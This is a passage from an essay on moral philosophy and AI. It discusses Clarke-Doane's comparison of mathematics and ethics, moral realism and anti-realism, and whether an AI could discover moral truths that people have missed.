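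Given moral axioms, Lean could check a theorem about welfare or duty as readily as one about numbers, but it would not justify the axioms in either case. Gilbert Harman, another philosopher, contrasted mathematics and morality on different grounds, arguing that scientists need mathematics to explain their observations but never seem to need moral principles. Clarke-Doane denies that this makes mathematical beliefs better justified empirically.

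So far, his view helps the four-step argument, because it makes ethics look less unusual. But he thinks mathematics is easier than ethics in one important way. In flat geometry, exactly one line through a point not on a given line is parallel to that line, while other geometries have none or many. As pure mathematics, all of these geometries are equally good. Clarke-Doane thinks the same about the axiom of choice, one of the usual axioms of set theory. Mathematicians can accept or reject it and study different structures as a result.

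Practical questions require a decision. If two doctors disagree about whether to switch off a patient's ventilator, they can't each explore the consequences of their own axioms and both be satisfied. AI can make real discoveries in mathematics without first finding the one correct set of axioms, but this may not be possible in ethics.

In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2024), Clarke-Doane makes an exception for arithmetic and accepts a single correct system of whole numbers. On this view, the Riemann hypothesis, which is equivalent to a statement about primes, presumably has one right answer. It is a better precedent for moral discovery than a theorem about exotic sets, but hardly anyone disputes the basic facts about whole numbers that arithmetic starts from.

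He argues that practical questions have objective answers only because they are not questions about facts. Even if every coherent moral system described something real, people would still have to choose which one to act on. *The Normative Pluriverse* criticises how he presents this challenge to moral realism but offers an improved version of it. If the challenge succeeds, an AI could know every moral fact without settling what anyone should do.

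### What realists and anti-realists can accept

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. For them, step 4 describes a real possibility, and past moral errors are a reason to take it seriously. If most people in some societies failed to see that slavery was wrong, people today are probably missing something too. But realists have to explain how anyone's beliefs could match facts that don't depend on minds. Berry, in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, describes the worry that human knowledge of such facts would be a mysterious coincidence. This worry is more pressing for an AI that got its moral beliefs from human writing and ratings, since these would pass on any error that people share.

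*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* expresses the hope that AI agents exploring "Platonic mathematical worlds" will shed light on whether people discover mathematics or invent it. If systems with no human mathematics in their training data kept arriving at groups and prime numbers, that would be some evidence for discovery, and so for mathematical realism. It would not settle whether people discover or invent morality.

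Anti-realists can grant steps 1 to 3 and still reject step 4. An error theorist thinks moral statements claim to describe objective facts, but that there are no such facts. A non-cognitivist thinks moral statements express emotions or attitudes, so they are neither true nor false. On either view, a more capable AI would not find moral truths, because there are none to find. Lu cautions that philosophers developed these theories for creatures with human feelings and desires, and would have to revise them before applying them to machines.

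Other anti-realists think that what is right depends on what people would value if they were better informed and had thought longer. They can accept a modest version of step 4. An AI might work out what people would come to value before anyone had recognised it, and people could test some of its predictions by reflecting and seeing whether they agreed. Human opinion would then be the right standard, because these truths would be about humans.
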